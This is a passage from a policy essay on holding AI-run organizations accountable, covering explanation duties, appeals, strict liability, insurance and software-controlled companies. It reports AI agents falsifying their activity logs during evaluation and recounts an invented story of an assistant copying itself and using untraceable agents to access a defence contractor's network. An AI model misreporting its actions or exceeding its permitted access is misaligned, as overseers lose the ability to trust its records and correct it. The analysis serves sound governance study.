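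Foreign competition came up explicitly in the consultation. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that, according to several firms, individual accountability deters candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. Opponents of extending the regime to stock exchanges and clearing houses argued that other countries had no similar rules, and the government does not currently plan to extend it. But respondents also complained that the yearly certificate had become a formality. If so, little would be lost by abolishing it. The regulators recognize that lighter rules may increase risk, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026).

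So far, the pressure has mostly removed paperwork and approvals while leaving a named person at the top. That fits the idea that personal answerability is easy to keep. It is weaker evidence that the named person gives the actual reasons, because hardly any enforcement has tested whether she does.

### A court that can test the explanation

A penalty for false reasons has little effect unless someone can show that the reasons are false. The EU's Court of Justice made this easier in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic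 involved. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her an algorithm is not enough, because she couldn't understand it. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers do something similar when they change the factor listed as decisive in a model's explanation.

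Companies had often refused to explain their scores, claiming trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. Making up an explanation therefore becomes riskier, because the authority or court may compare it with the real procedure.

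The ruling has limits, though. It covers only fully automated decisions, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. The Court had already partly closed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Somebody also has to sue or complain, and few people would go to court over a €10 phone contract. The ruling gives customers grounds to challenge a decision, but whether the challenge can change the decision is a question of contestability.

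### An executive who believes the software

The hardest case for answerability is one in which nobody is dishonest. Suppose a customer asks a bank's head of lending why the bank refused her a loan. The head of lending asks the software, which gives low income as the reason. The head of lending finds this convincing and repeats it in a signed letter. In fact, the software refused the loan because of the customer's job changes.

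The bank has failed to meet the standard because the reason it gave is false, even if the executive was sincere. If the software's account had been true, the customer would have received the actual reason, but only by luck, since the executive would have signed the account whether or not it was true.

Her reliance on the software differs from an executive's usual reliance on a subordinate's report, because she could question a subordinate and discipline them for a false report. Sparrow (2025) argues in *The Testimony Gap* that if machines can't be held responsible, this limits when their outputs can count as reasons for belief. For the bank, this suggests that the executive should treat the software's explanation like an instrument reading, which she can trust only if someone has tested the instrument.

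In 2023 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to check what a supplier had told his bank. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB in 2018, when it moved its customers to a new computer system and many of them lost access to their accounts. The supplier had assured TSB that it was ready. An executive who repeats an AI system's account without testing it is in a similar position.

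Testing costs little for a loan application. Suppose the application contains 50 facts and each run of the software costs 10 cents. The software's answers vary a little, so the tester runs each version of the application ten times.

| Check | Runs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the stated reason | 20, including 10 on the original | $2 | Other facts that also mattered |
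| Change each of the 50 facts in turn | 500 | $50 | Facts that matter only in combination |
| Change every pair of facts | 12,250 | $1,225 | Combinations of three or more |

Changing only the stated reason can also be misleading. If the customer had missed several payments as well, the software might refuse her at any income, even though her low income was a real reason for the refusal. Someone also has to choose realistic changes and interpret the results. If that takes an analyst an hour, the cost of the check rises from $50 to $110.

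The bank can test a random sample of its letters instead of all of them. If 1% of its explanations are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false explanation. Checking 300 would cost about $33,000 a year, compared with $300,000 for an analyst to look up every reason. The bank can use the sample to judge whether to trust the software in general, but a customer who disputes her own letter is still entitled to a check of her own case.

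The tester shouldn't depend on the software's own records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system that monitors an AI agent should write the record of the agent's actions, never the agent itself. It cites a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their activity logs. It also calls for a named person on every consequential decision, and claims that signing forms doesn't slow surgeons or pilots down. But Cigna's doctors also signed their names, and the problem was that they did it too quickly.

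British regulators have not yet made clear how much checking they expect from senior managers. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA for guidance on this by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. In October the FCA published examples of good practice, but no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand AI risks in their area and seek expert advice where needed. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail, and criticizes firms that explain how a model works without demonstrating good outcomes.

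This is sensible as consumer protection, but requiring good outcomes is different from requiring true reasons. A bank whose loans turn out well on average may still have told one applicant something false. If most banks come to rely on their software's own explanations, regulators may start to accept that reliance as a reasonable step, which would weaken answerability by redefining it.

Even a strict regulator would have trouble checking the reasons given by AI agents that manage a business for months. A loan application is a fixed file that anyone can run through the model again. But when Luna, the agent managing the shop in San Francisco, recommended dismissing a worker, it had already exchanged months of messages with people who reacted to what it wrote. To test whether lateness was the actual reason, someone would have to replay those months with a punctual worker and guess how everyone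 would have replied. That test could easily cost more than the job pays, while the agent can write a plausible reason for a few cents.

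## Contestability: affected people can challenge a decision and have it changed

A dismissed worker can get her job back without anyone finding out why she lost it. If an AI manager recommended her dismissal after months of messages that nobody can replay, an appeal panel can still look at her attendance record, hear her side and reinstate her.

But if nobody learns why the software recommended dismissing her, it may recommend dismissing the next worker for the same bad reason. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one government decision can uncover errors that affect many others. Someone has to look for the cause of the bad decision to find those errors.

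### What a challenge needs

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the fair procedure that American law requires before the government takes something from a person. Proposals in the United States had focused on checking AI systems in advance or as a whole. A regulator can learn from such checks how often the software is wrong, but they don't help the people affected by its errors.

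To be of any use to that person, the right needs five parts:

- *Notice.* She has to learn that someone, or something, made a decision about her. A job applicant can't appeal if software silently drops her application.
- *Grounds.* The rules have to say what counts as an objection. If she may argue only that the software misread her file, she can't argue that it applied an unfair rule.
- *A forum.* Some body has to receive the challenge and answer it in reasonable time.
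- *An independent decider.* Whoever hears the challenge should not have made the first decision or gain from upholding it.
- *Power to reverse.* The decider has to be able to change the outcome, not just recommend a change.

The usual legal model is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes, or the person has explicitly consented to. Under Article 22(3), an organization that uses the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

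The paragraph leaves several of the five parts open. It lists no grounds and sets no deadline, and the human who intervenes works for the organization that made the decision. It also doesn't say that this person can reverse the decision, although *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from the EU-funded project PANELFIT, says a reviewer needs the authority and capability to do so.

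Even this limited protection is under pressure. Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a proposed reform of EU data law would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between the member states later dropped the proposal.

### Cheap because few people use it

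Suppose an organization refuses *N* requests a year and people challenge a share *a* of them. If each challenge costs *h* to hear, and a share *w* succeed at a cost of *v* each, the right costs the organization

$$C = Na(h + wv)$$

The cost is small when *a* is small. The best figures on *a* and *w* come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about 33 million mostly older Americans in place of the government's own Medicare. These plans require advance approval for many treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

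That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so roughly nine refusals in ten stood. The 80% reversal rate probably overstates the share of mistakes among uncontested refusals, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. KFF, a health policy research organization, also notes that some of the original requests may just have lacked the right documents. But if appeals would have reversed even 10.5% of the uncontested refusals, then as many mistakes stood as appeals corrected.

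At these rates, an insurer also has little reason to avoid wrongful refusals. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 and an appeal costs $100 to hear. If wrongly refused patients appeal and win at the average rates, a wrongful refusal costs the insurer about $104 on average, compared with $1,000 for approving the treatment. (This ignores lawsuits, fines and patients who change insurers.) If half of them appealed, the refusal would cost about $450. So the right to appeal gives fairly good protection to the patients who use it but does little for the rest, and it costs insurers little because most wrongly refused patients don't appeal.

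Centene, one of the largest of these insurers, refused 12.3% of requests in 2024 and reversed 95.5% of the refusals that patients appealed. The company may refuse freely and give in to anyone who complains, or doctors may often send it incomplete forms. The published data fit both explanations.

Newer figures suggest that the independent decider matters. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that in 2025 six large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals of non-urgent requests that patients appealed. Large insurers reversed only 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. The 2024 Medicare Advantage figure covered all insurers and included urgent requests, so the difference is not necessarily a decline. The 2025 data don't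 include the share of refusals appealed.

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The other two programs have no such step. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it because the programs also cover different patients and treatments.

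### When software writes the appeal

Appeals are rare partly because they take effort, and AI removes much of it. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes a California patient who wanted his insurer to cover a particular spinal surgeon. He used Claimable, an AI-assisted appeal service, to send an eleven-page appeal citing federal regulations and case law. In it, he demanded that the insurer name the reviewing physician and that this physician be someone other than the person who issued the first refusal. Few patients would have known they could ask for an independent reviewer.

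In March 2026, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, expected complaints to fall from 210,000 to 199,000 in the coming year, partly because it had begun charging professional representatives who bring complaints for others (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). It now expects 228,600 and is budgeting for 273,100 the year after, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. The service attributes the rise to the growing use of AI and the cost of living, but doesn't say how much is due to each.

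The ombudsman proposed raising the fee that financial firms pay it per case from £650 to £680 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). Its new budget allows for 74,100 more complaints than the old one. If firms paid £680 for each of these, they would owe about £50m more a year.

Complaints are also getting longer. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), summarizing reporting by the *Guardian*, quotes the head of an association of council lawyers as saying that a typical complaint to a British council has grown from about two pages to about 20. One ran to 200 pages. Employment tribunals received 14,000 new claims from individual workers between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, though nobody has counted how many of these workers used AI. Researchers call swamping public bodies with AI-written requests "agentic flooding", according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026).

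The most careful evidence comes from American federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines about 2.8 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share brought by plaintiffs without a lawyer was 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. It had been nearly flat before the release and then rose by about three percentage points a year. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds a similar break in court data that also count self-represented defendants. Between 2019 and 2025, cases with a self-represented party grew by 62%, while other cases fell by 3%.

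Neither result proves that AI caused the increase. Cohen-Sasson did look for signs of AI in the text of complaints on civil rights and certain other statutes, and estimated that AI accounted for 13.9% of the recent ones written without a court form. Plaintiffs whose complaints looked AI-written were no more likely to win than the others, and courts dismissed 61.1% of their complaints, compared with 53.6% of the rest. AI may write bad complaints, or it may let people file weak cases they would once have abandoned.

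Both papers also found that self-representation fell in social security cases, where people challenge a government decision about their benefits. These cases are closer to ordinary appeals than most lawsuits. Representatives with legally capped fees already handle most of them, so there may have been little unmet demand for AI to meet. Making challenges easier to write probably increases their number most where help used to be scarce or expensive.

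More appeals raise *a*, and longer appeals raise *h*. In the insurer example, the right would survive until people appealed 25% of refusals, or 12.5% if longer appeals doubled the cost of hearing each one.

### Narrowing the right or automating the reviewer

Organizations can't simply ignore these appeals. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* advises them to treat a complaint written by AI like any other. But they can make complaining harder. Some British ombudsmen are limiting the length of complaints or the number of attachments, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* notes that before chatbots, the work of writing a complaint discouraged frivolous ones. A length limit does little to discourage them now, since AI can write short complaints too.

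A fee is a better filter, but it also keeps out people with good cases and no money. A flat fee would deter strong and weak cases equally, while a fee charged only to losers would deter weak cases more. Professional representatives pay £260 when the Financial Ombudsman Service decides for the firm. If only losers paid that fee, someone with an 80% chance of winning would expect to pay £52, and someone with a 20% chance £208.

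The ombudsman is also narrowing access in other ways. In October 2026 it gained wider powers to dismiss complaints, and it plans a registration stage at which complainants must supply core information before an investigation starts. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) cites a survey in which about a quarter of people said earlier requests for information could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. The service justified these changes mainly on grounds of efficiency, not AI. It used its earlier, narrower dismissal powers sparingly, on just over 1,000 of more than 225,000 complaints in 2024/25.

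Competition influenced the government's own reforms more directly. City AM's *Government overhauls FOS to curb ‘quasi-regulator’ role* links them to the Treasury's aim of making British finance more competitive. The reforms set a ten-year limit on bringing complaints, with exceptions, and require the ombudsman to consult the financial regulator when rules are ambiguous. A time limit leaves most complainants as well protected as before, but people who discover the harm too late lose the right to complain.

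An organization can have AI read appeals instead of turning people away. Executives at nearly every major American health insurer have told investors that using AI for coverage decisions would save money, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*. Patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group describe software that requests approval for a treatment, refuses it, appeals the refusal and reviews the appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, which presents an advocacy group's report on the filings, notes that a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the technology. South Africa's financial ombudsman receives AI-written material from both complainants and firms, but people still write its responses, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*.

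An automated reviewer would not satisfy Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which requires human intervention, but it could satisfy the contestability standard if it did not tend to repeat the first decision's mistakes. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 patients and all of them appeal. A separate reviewer that gets 10% of such cases wrong would reverse 900 refusals. If the same software reread the same files and repeated its mistake 90% of the time, it would reverse only 100. A company using either reviewer could truthfully advertise a free appeal with an answer in minutes, so patients could not tell from the advertisement which appeal corrects more mistakes.

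Outsiders can expose a company that handles appeals poorly by having an independent reviewer check a sample of the refusals it upheld on appeal. A company that isn't checked this way would save money by letting the software review its own decisions. With the check, AI could make contestability cheaper than it was before, even if everyone appealed.

### Harm without a decision to appeal

Many people whom an organization harms never receive a decision from it. If an AI-run retailer sells below cost until the shop across the street closes, the shopkeeper has no decision to appeal. The same is true of people living near a factory whose software chose a cheaper filter, and of workers abroad who lose their jobs when a purchasing program switches suppliers.

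Competition may even shift harm toward people who have no decision to challenge. A lender that has to hear appeals from rejected applicants can show its advertisements only to people it expects to accept. The people it leaves out are no more likely to get a loan than before, but they receive no notice, and the lender spends nothing on appeals from them.

One reply is that groups or public bodies can bring the challenge for them. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several kinds of group rights to contest AI systems. Existing group lawsuits are narrower. In a class action described in IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*, patients allege that an algorithm contributed to UnitedHealth's refusals of nursing-home care. Such a suit can help patients who would never have appealed alone, but they can sue together because each of them received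 a refusal. The factory's neighbours would need a broader right, and a court willing to hear people who were never the subject of a decision.

Public bodies can act without waiting for a complaint, if they have the staff. The public services ombudsman for Wales has been able to open investigations on its own initiative since 2019. Haines's *Watchdog 'stretched to limit' amid deluge of complaints* reports that by October 2025 it had launched two, on homelessness and on carers' needs, and was planning another on social housing. It had also received a record 3,500 formal complaints in a year. Its casework director said that AI tools were contributing to the surge, partly by prompting people to complain before they had raised the issue with the public body concerned.

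The ombudsman warned that a budget cut could jeopardize the investigations it starts without a complaint. AI-written complaints could do the same by taking up the time of staff who might otherwise investigate on behalf of people who haven't complained. Making it easier for some people to contest decisions could therefore leave others less protected.

The reply works best for competitors, who have the money, evidence and motive to go to a competition authority. It works less well for the public, whose protection depends on a regulator's budget and priorities. Foreigners are worst off, since a national ombudsman or regulator answers to its own government and has little reason to help people abroad.

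## Outcome accountability: paying for harm however the decision was made

A factory's neighbours can't appeal against its choice of a cheaper filter, but if its pollution makes them ill, they may be able to make it pay their medical bills. They don't need to have received a decision about themselves, or to know whether a manager or a program chose the filter. Outcome accountability can therefore protect people whom contestability leaves out. It also seems to be the easiest standard for an AI-run firm to operate under.

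### Judging the result instead of the method

Much of liability law, by contrast, depends on how carefully the defendant acted. Suppose a delivery robot run by a company's software breaks a pedestrian's leg. Under fault-based liability, she has to show that the company was careless. The court looks at how the company tested the brakes, who was watching the robots, and whether a sensible company would have done more. A company may lose because it dismissed its supervisors.

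Under strict liability, a person injured by a company's robot has to show only that the robot hit her and what the injury cost. The company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, and having supervisors does not reduce what it owes. Many legal systems already treat blasting with explosives roughly this way.

Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that there is money to compensate victims. A city could ban robots from its pavements unless they are insured for injuries to others up to a fixed sum, as most countries require for cars. A performance standard limits how much harm is allowed. The city might allow two injuries per million kilometres and fine or suspend any company that exceeds this limit. The fine doesn't compensate an injured pedestrian, but the city can act without waiting for her to sue.

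### Why an AI-run firm could live with it

Suppose two delivery companies each make a million deliveries a year and pay an average of $50,000 in compensation per injury. One has human dispatchers who approve the difficult routes, and its robots injure 20 people a year, so it pays $1m. The other is AI-run and injures 12, so it pays $600,000. The AI-run company saves $400,000 in compensation as well as the dispatchers' wages. If it injured 40 people instead, it would pay $2m, and dispatchers might be worth their wages.

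Neither company has to slow down for a court or a regulator. Each can choose its own mix of people and software, and the one that does less harm gains an advantage. This is the best argument that outcome accountability would survive competition, and it is a good one as long as both companies pay for the harm they cause.

But a company can also gain by not paying. The company that injures 12 people would save $600,000 a year, and the one that injures 40 would save $2m. The most harmful companies therefore have the most to gain from evading the standard, and competition will favour them if evasion is easy.

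### Harm that never reaches the accounts

For a firm to bear the cost of a harm, someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the firm, a court has to put the right price on it, and the firm has to pay. Call the shares that get through these stages *n*, *a*, *v* and *p*. The firm then bears a share of the harm equal to

$$b = n \cdot a \cdot v \cdot p$$

If victims notice 80% of harms and trace 60% of those, courts award 75% of the true loss, and firms pay 90% of what they owe, *b* is about 32%. Each of the four figures is at least 60%, but together they mean that a precaution saves the firm money only if each dollar spent on it prevents more than about $3.10 of harm.

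Unlike a pedestrian with a broken leg, a tenant may not notice the harm when she pays $20 a month too much because her landlord's pricing software has stopped undercutting other landlords. If 50,000 tenants overpay by that amount, they lose $12m a year in total, but each has a claim worth only $240 a year. Few would sue alone even if they knew. A group lawsuit can help if someone discovers the overcharge and a court accepts that the tenants have enough in common to sue together.

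Tracing harm to a firm may get harder as AI agents hire one another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tells a story about a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection, which is a crime. The open-source agents no longer exist. The logs show that an agent with an unfamiliar version number approved the connection, and no company admits to having run it.

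The story is invented, but its incentive is realistic. Arbel and colleagues point out that everyone who makes or uses an agent risks liability for it and would prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

Even after a victim has found the right firm, a court may undervalue the harm, especially lost privacy or a damaged reputation, which are harder to add up than medical bills. Some cases may never reach that point, as in Critch's Production Web stories.

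Courts can make up for the cases they miss by raising damages in the cases they do see. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that a firm held liable for only one in three of the harms it causes should pay three times the loss when it is held liable. On average, this restores the firm's incentive to be careful, if courts have a decent estimate of how many cases they miss. The method fails when the firm can't pay the larger sum.

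### Firms with too little to lose

Shavell analysed firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company stores batteries in a rented warehouse, and a fire would cost the neighbours $10m. The chance of a fire is 2% a year, or 1% if the company spends $50,000 a year on safety. The spending prevents an average of $100,000 of harm a year, so it is worthwhile for society. A company with $10m would spend the money. But a company with $1m can't lose more than $1m, so the spending would save it only $10,000 a year, and it would have no financial reason to spend $50,000.

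In the table, an insurance premium equals the average payout, without the insurer's own costs.

| Company | Spends on safety? | Yearly cost to the company | Average harm left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m in assets | Yes | $150,000 | None |
| $1m in assets | No | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| $1m, compulsory $10m policy, insurer inspects | Yes | $150,000 | None |
| $1m, compulsory $10m policy, insurer can't inspect | No | $200,000 | None |

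If insurance is not compulsory, the poorer company has an advantage of $130,000 a year over the richer one, without breaking any safety rule or hiding anything. It also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since most of the benefit would go to the neighbours. In a competitive market, companies like this one would grow, even though strict liability would still be the law.

Compulsory insurance removes the advantage, and it can also prevent fires if the insurer is able to inspect the warehouse and charge less for a safe one. If the insurer can't inspect it, the premium is the same whether or not the warehouse is safe, and the company saves its $50,000. The neighbours are then compensated for a fire but face twice the risk of one. To set the right premium for an AI-run firm, an insurer would have to learn a good deal about how the firm works, and it might require human review as a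 condition of cover. Outcome accountability would then no longer leave the firm entirely free to choose its methods.

A rich company can also limit how much victims can collect by splitting into smaller companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a man hit by a taxi in New York sued the owner of the taxi business. He alleged that the owner had divided the business into ten companies with two taxis each, and that each taxi carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. In 1966 the state's highest court held that thin funding and minimum insurance did not by themselves make the owner personally liable. Compulsory insurance did not solve the problem because the required amount was too low.

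AI-run firms could be unusually good at splitting into small companies. They can rent their computing power, own almost nothing, and have software handle the paperwork for hundreds of companies. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and the need to fund each company to discourage splitting, and note that AT&T has not split into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T needs people to run its subsidiaries, which an AI-run firm might not, and the saving in the warehouse example would cover many registration fees.

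Some harms are too large for any firm to pay for. A company worth $5 billion that might cause $500 billion of damage can pay at most 1% of it, and if the victims include the courts and everyone who could sue, it pays nothing. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging for such risks in advance, through extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If an accident that cost $1m had a one in 1,000 chance of costing $10 billion, the extra damages would be around $10m. A court would have to estimate that probability without good data, and the proposal does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first.

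### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurers have become warier of covering AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, produced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

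If a firm's insurance excludes harm caused by AI, the firm is still liable for that harm, but the insurer won't pay. A large firm can pay from its own funds, while a small one becomes judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay damages. Some specialist insurers do sell AI cover.

Insurers worry most about many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all the companies use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer might not survive the bad year.

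Compulsory insurance could amount to a ban if no insurer will sell it. A government that wants the industry to grow would then be tempted to lower the required amount, exempt AI firms or cover the largest losses itself. If it covered those losses, taxpayers would compensate the victims, and the firms would bear only part of the cost of the harm they cause.

### What European law will cover

In 2020 the European Parliament called for something close to full outcome accountability. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable, up to €2m for death or injury, and would have had to carry insurance. The European Commission proposed a weaker AI Liability Directive in 2022. It kept fault-based liability but would have made fault easier to prove. Courts would have been able to order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, to presume that a company's fault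 had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It was unclear whether the old directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one does, including AI systems. Manufacturers must pay for injury, property damage and certain losses of data caused by a defective product, even if they weren't careless. If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving her case, a court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, but she must still show that what the court presumes is likely.

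A manufacturer can't escape liability by moving outside the EU. The victim can then also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, and in some cases from the warehouse company that shipped the product. The directive's reach thus depends on access to the EU market.

The directive still falls far short of making AI-run organizations pay for all the harm they do. Victims can claim only if a product was defective, but a safe product can also cause harm when an organization uses it badly. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a policyholder whose insurance claim was wrongly refused, a rejected borrower and a dismissed worker would have to rely on other laws. It also doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance.

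### Companies with no people behind them

All these rules assume that there is a person or a solvent company to sue. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows companies that no human owns or runs. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the procedure for a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
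2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. She transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. She resigns, and the LLC has no members left.

The software isn't a legal person, but it can now make contracts and hold property through the company, and it doesn't have to be very intelligent to do so. Bayern suggests that a lawyer on retainer could defend the company in court, since otherwise it might lose lawsuits by failing to respond.

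Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member has left. In Bayern's account, Scherer concedes that the procedure may fit the letter of some statutes but thinks it violates their purpose. Bayern replies that a founder can avoid the problem by creating two LLCs, making each a member of the other and then resigning from both. Each company then still has a member, though no person is involved. He adds that if one state's courts accept this, other states will almost certainly recognize the companies formed there.

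In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that a company can exist for long without members, but accepts that two companies can own each other. He considers such companies a danger to humanity.

*Software can lawfully control most kinds of company.* Bayern had thought that software could not control corporations because their directors must be human. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation in Delaware, with a charter that says it has no board and that an LLC manages it. Delaware accepted the charter. He also examined the laws of eight jurisdictions outside the United States, including the Cayman Islands and Switzerland. All eight required a company to have an owner from the start, but the owner could be another company. Five required a human representative, but in most of those, the representative could be someone who follows the software's instructions and can be replaced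 by it at will.

*A company can change the law that governs it.* It can merge into a new company elsewhere, or sell its assets to one and dissolve. In many places it can simply convert. Its offices, customers and equipment can stay where they are. Other governments generally let it keep doing business and leave its internal rules to the place where it is registered.

*It can hide who controls it.* LoPucki describes an experiment in which the political scientist J. C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company for him. Seventeen were willing without independent proof of his identity. Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation with hired stand-ins as its director and shareholders. One of the five largest American banks opened an account for it after seeing a scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

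*Governments that sell company registrations have little reason to ban companies run by software.* In 2005 Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from registrations. LoPucki concludes that a state that banned such companies would lose fees and achieve nothing, because founders would register elsewhere.

Bayern sees little additional danger, since software can already do nearly all of this with the help of one willing person. LoPucki answers that a human collaborator has a conscience and can go to prison, and that a company without human collaborators is easy to copy. If such a company had a copy in each of ten countries, he points out, and each government had a 90% chance of banning it, an average of one copy would survive. The chance that at least one survived would be 65% if the governments decided independently, but only 10% if they all acted together.

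The evidence for the hiding step is old, but the part about the United States may still hold. LoPucki cited an estimate that a disclosure bill had a 1% chance of passing Congress. Congress later passed a similar law, which took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States.

The step about changing jurisdictions is less convincing for companies that sell to the public. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize any assets left within its territory, and that an American state may exclude outside companies from local business as long as it doesn't interfere with interstate commerce. A city can require insurance for every delivery robot on its streets, wherever the robot's owner is registered. This would cover an AI-run delivery company but not a ransomware business that takes payment in cryptocurrency. LoPucki expects companies run by software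 to prosper first in crime, which makes them a serious problem for the police but not necessarily a rival that could drive lawful firms out of business.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from LoPucki. They want the law to create companies for AI systems to run, so that those companies can be held liable. In their proposal, an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, can own property, make contracts and defend itself in court. Its owners must be human, and a public register records who they are.

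Each A-corp has a digital certificate, backed by a secret key that works like a signature. The owner gives the key to an AI manager, which can issue more limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to read network settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the permission against the register before it deals with the agent. Every action leaves a record that leads back to the A-corp and its owner, so the FBI agents in the router story would have known where to start their investigation. The A-corp can't defend itself by claiming that an agent exceeded its authority, because the law treats anything done with the A-corp's certificate as the A-corp's own act.

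Owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or ordered the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and say they would accept stricter rules if experience supported them. But without a minimum capital or insurance requirement, an A-corp could easily end up like the battery company with $1m.

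Their more unusual claim is that A-corps would make AI systems respond to the law directly. Whatever goal an AI manager pursues, it needs money and computing power. Damages take these away, so a capable manager would avoid incurring them, even if it had no regard for the law. It would also be careful about sharing the key, since an agent with different goals could spend the A-corp's money on them. Some managers would get this wrong, and their A-corps would run out of money and close. Over time, the surviving A-corps would be those whose agents work towards consistent goals, which makes them good targets for legal penalties.

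The argument against human oversight relies on the same kind of selection, but here selection is supposed to help. Whether it does depends on the share of harm that A-corps pay for. An A-corp that can earn $1m by causing $3m of harm still expects a $40,000 profit if it expects to pay for 32% of the harm. Selection removes A-corps that lose money, and a harmful one that rarely pays may lose less than a careful one. An A-corp's goals can also be consistent without being good for people.

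Arbel and colleagues don't expect the market alone to spread A-corps widely enough. Customers may prefer to deal with a registered agent, but a pedestrian hit by a robot never chose to deal with it. Dishonest agents can show forged certificates to people who don't know how to check them. Buyers of illegal goods don't want a record of the purchase, and some lawful businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with, because checking costs money and could lose them sales.

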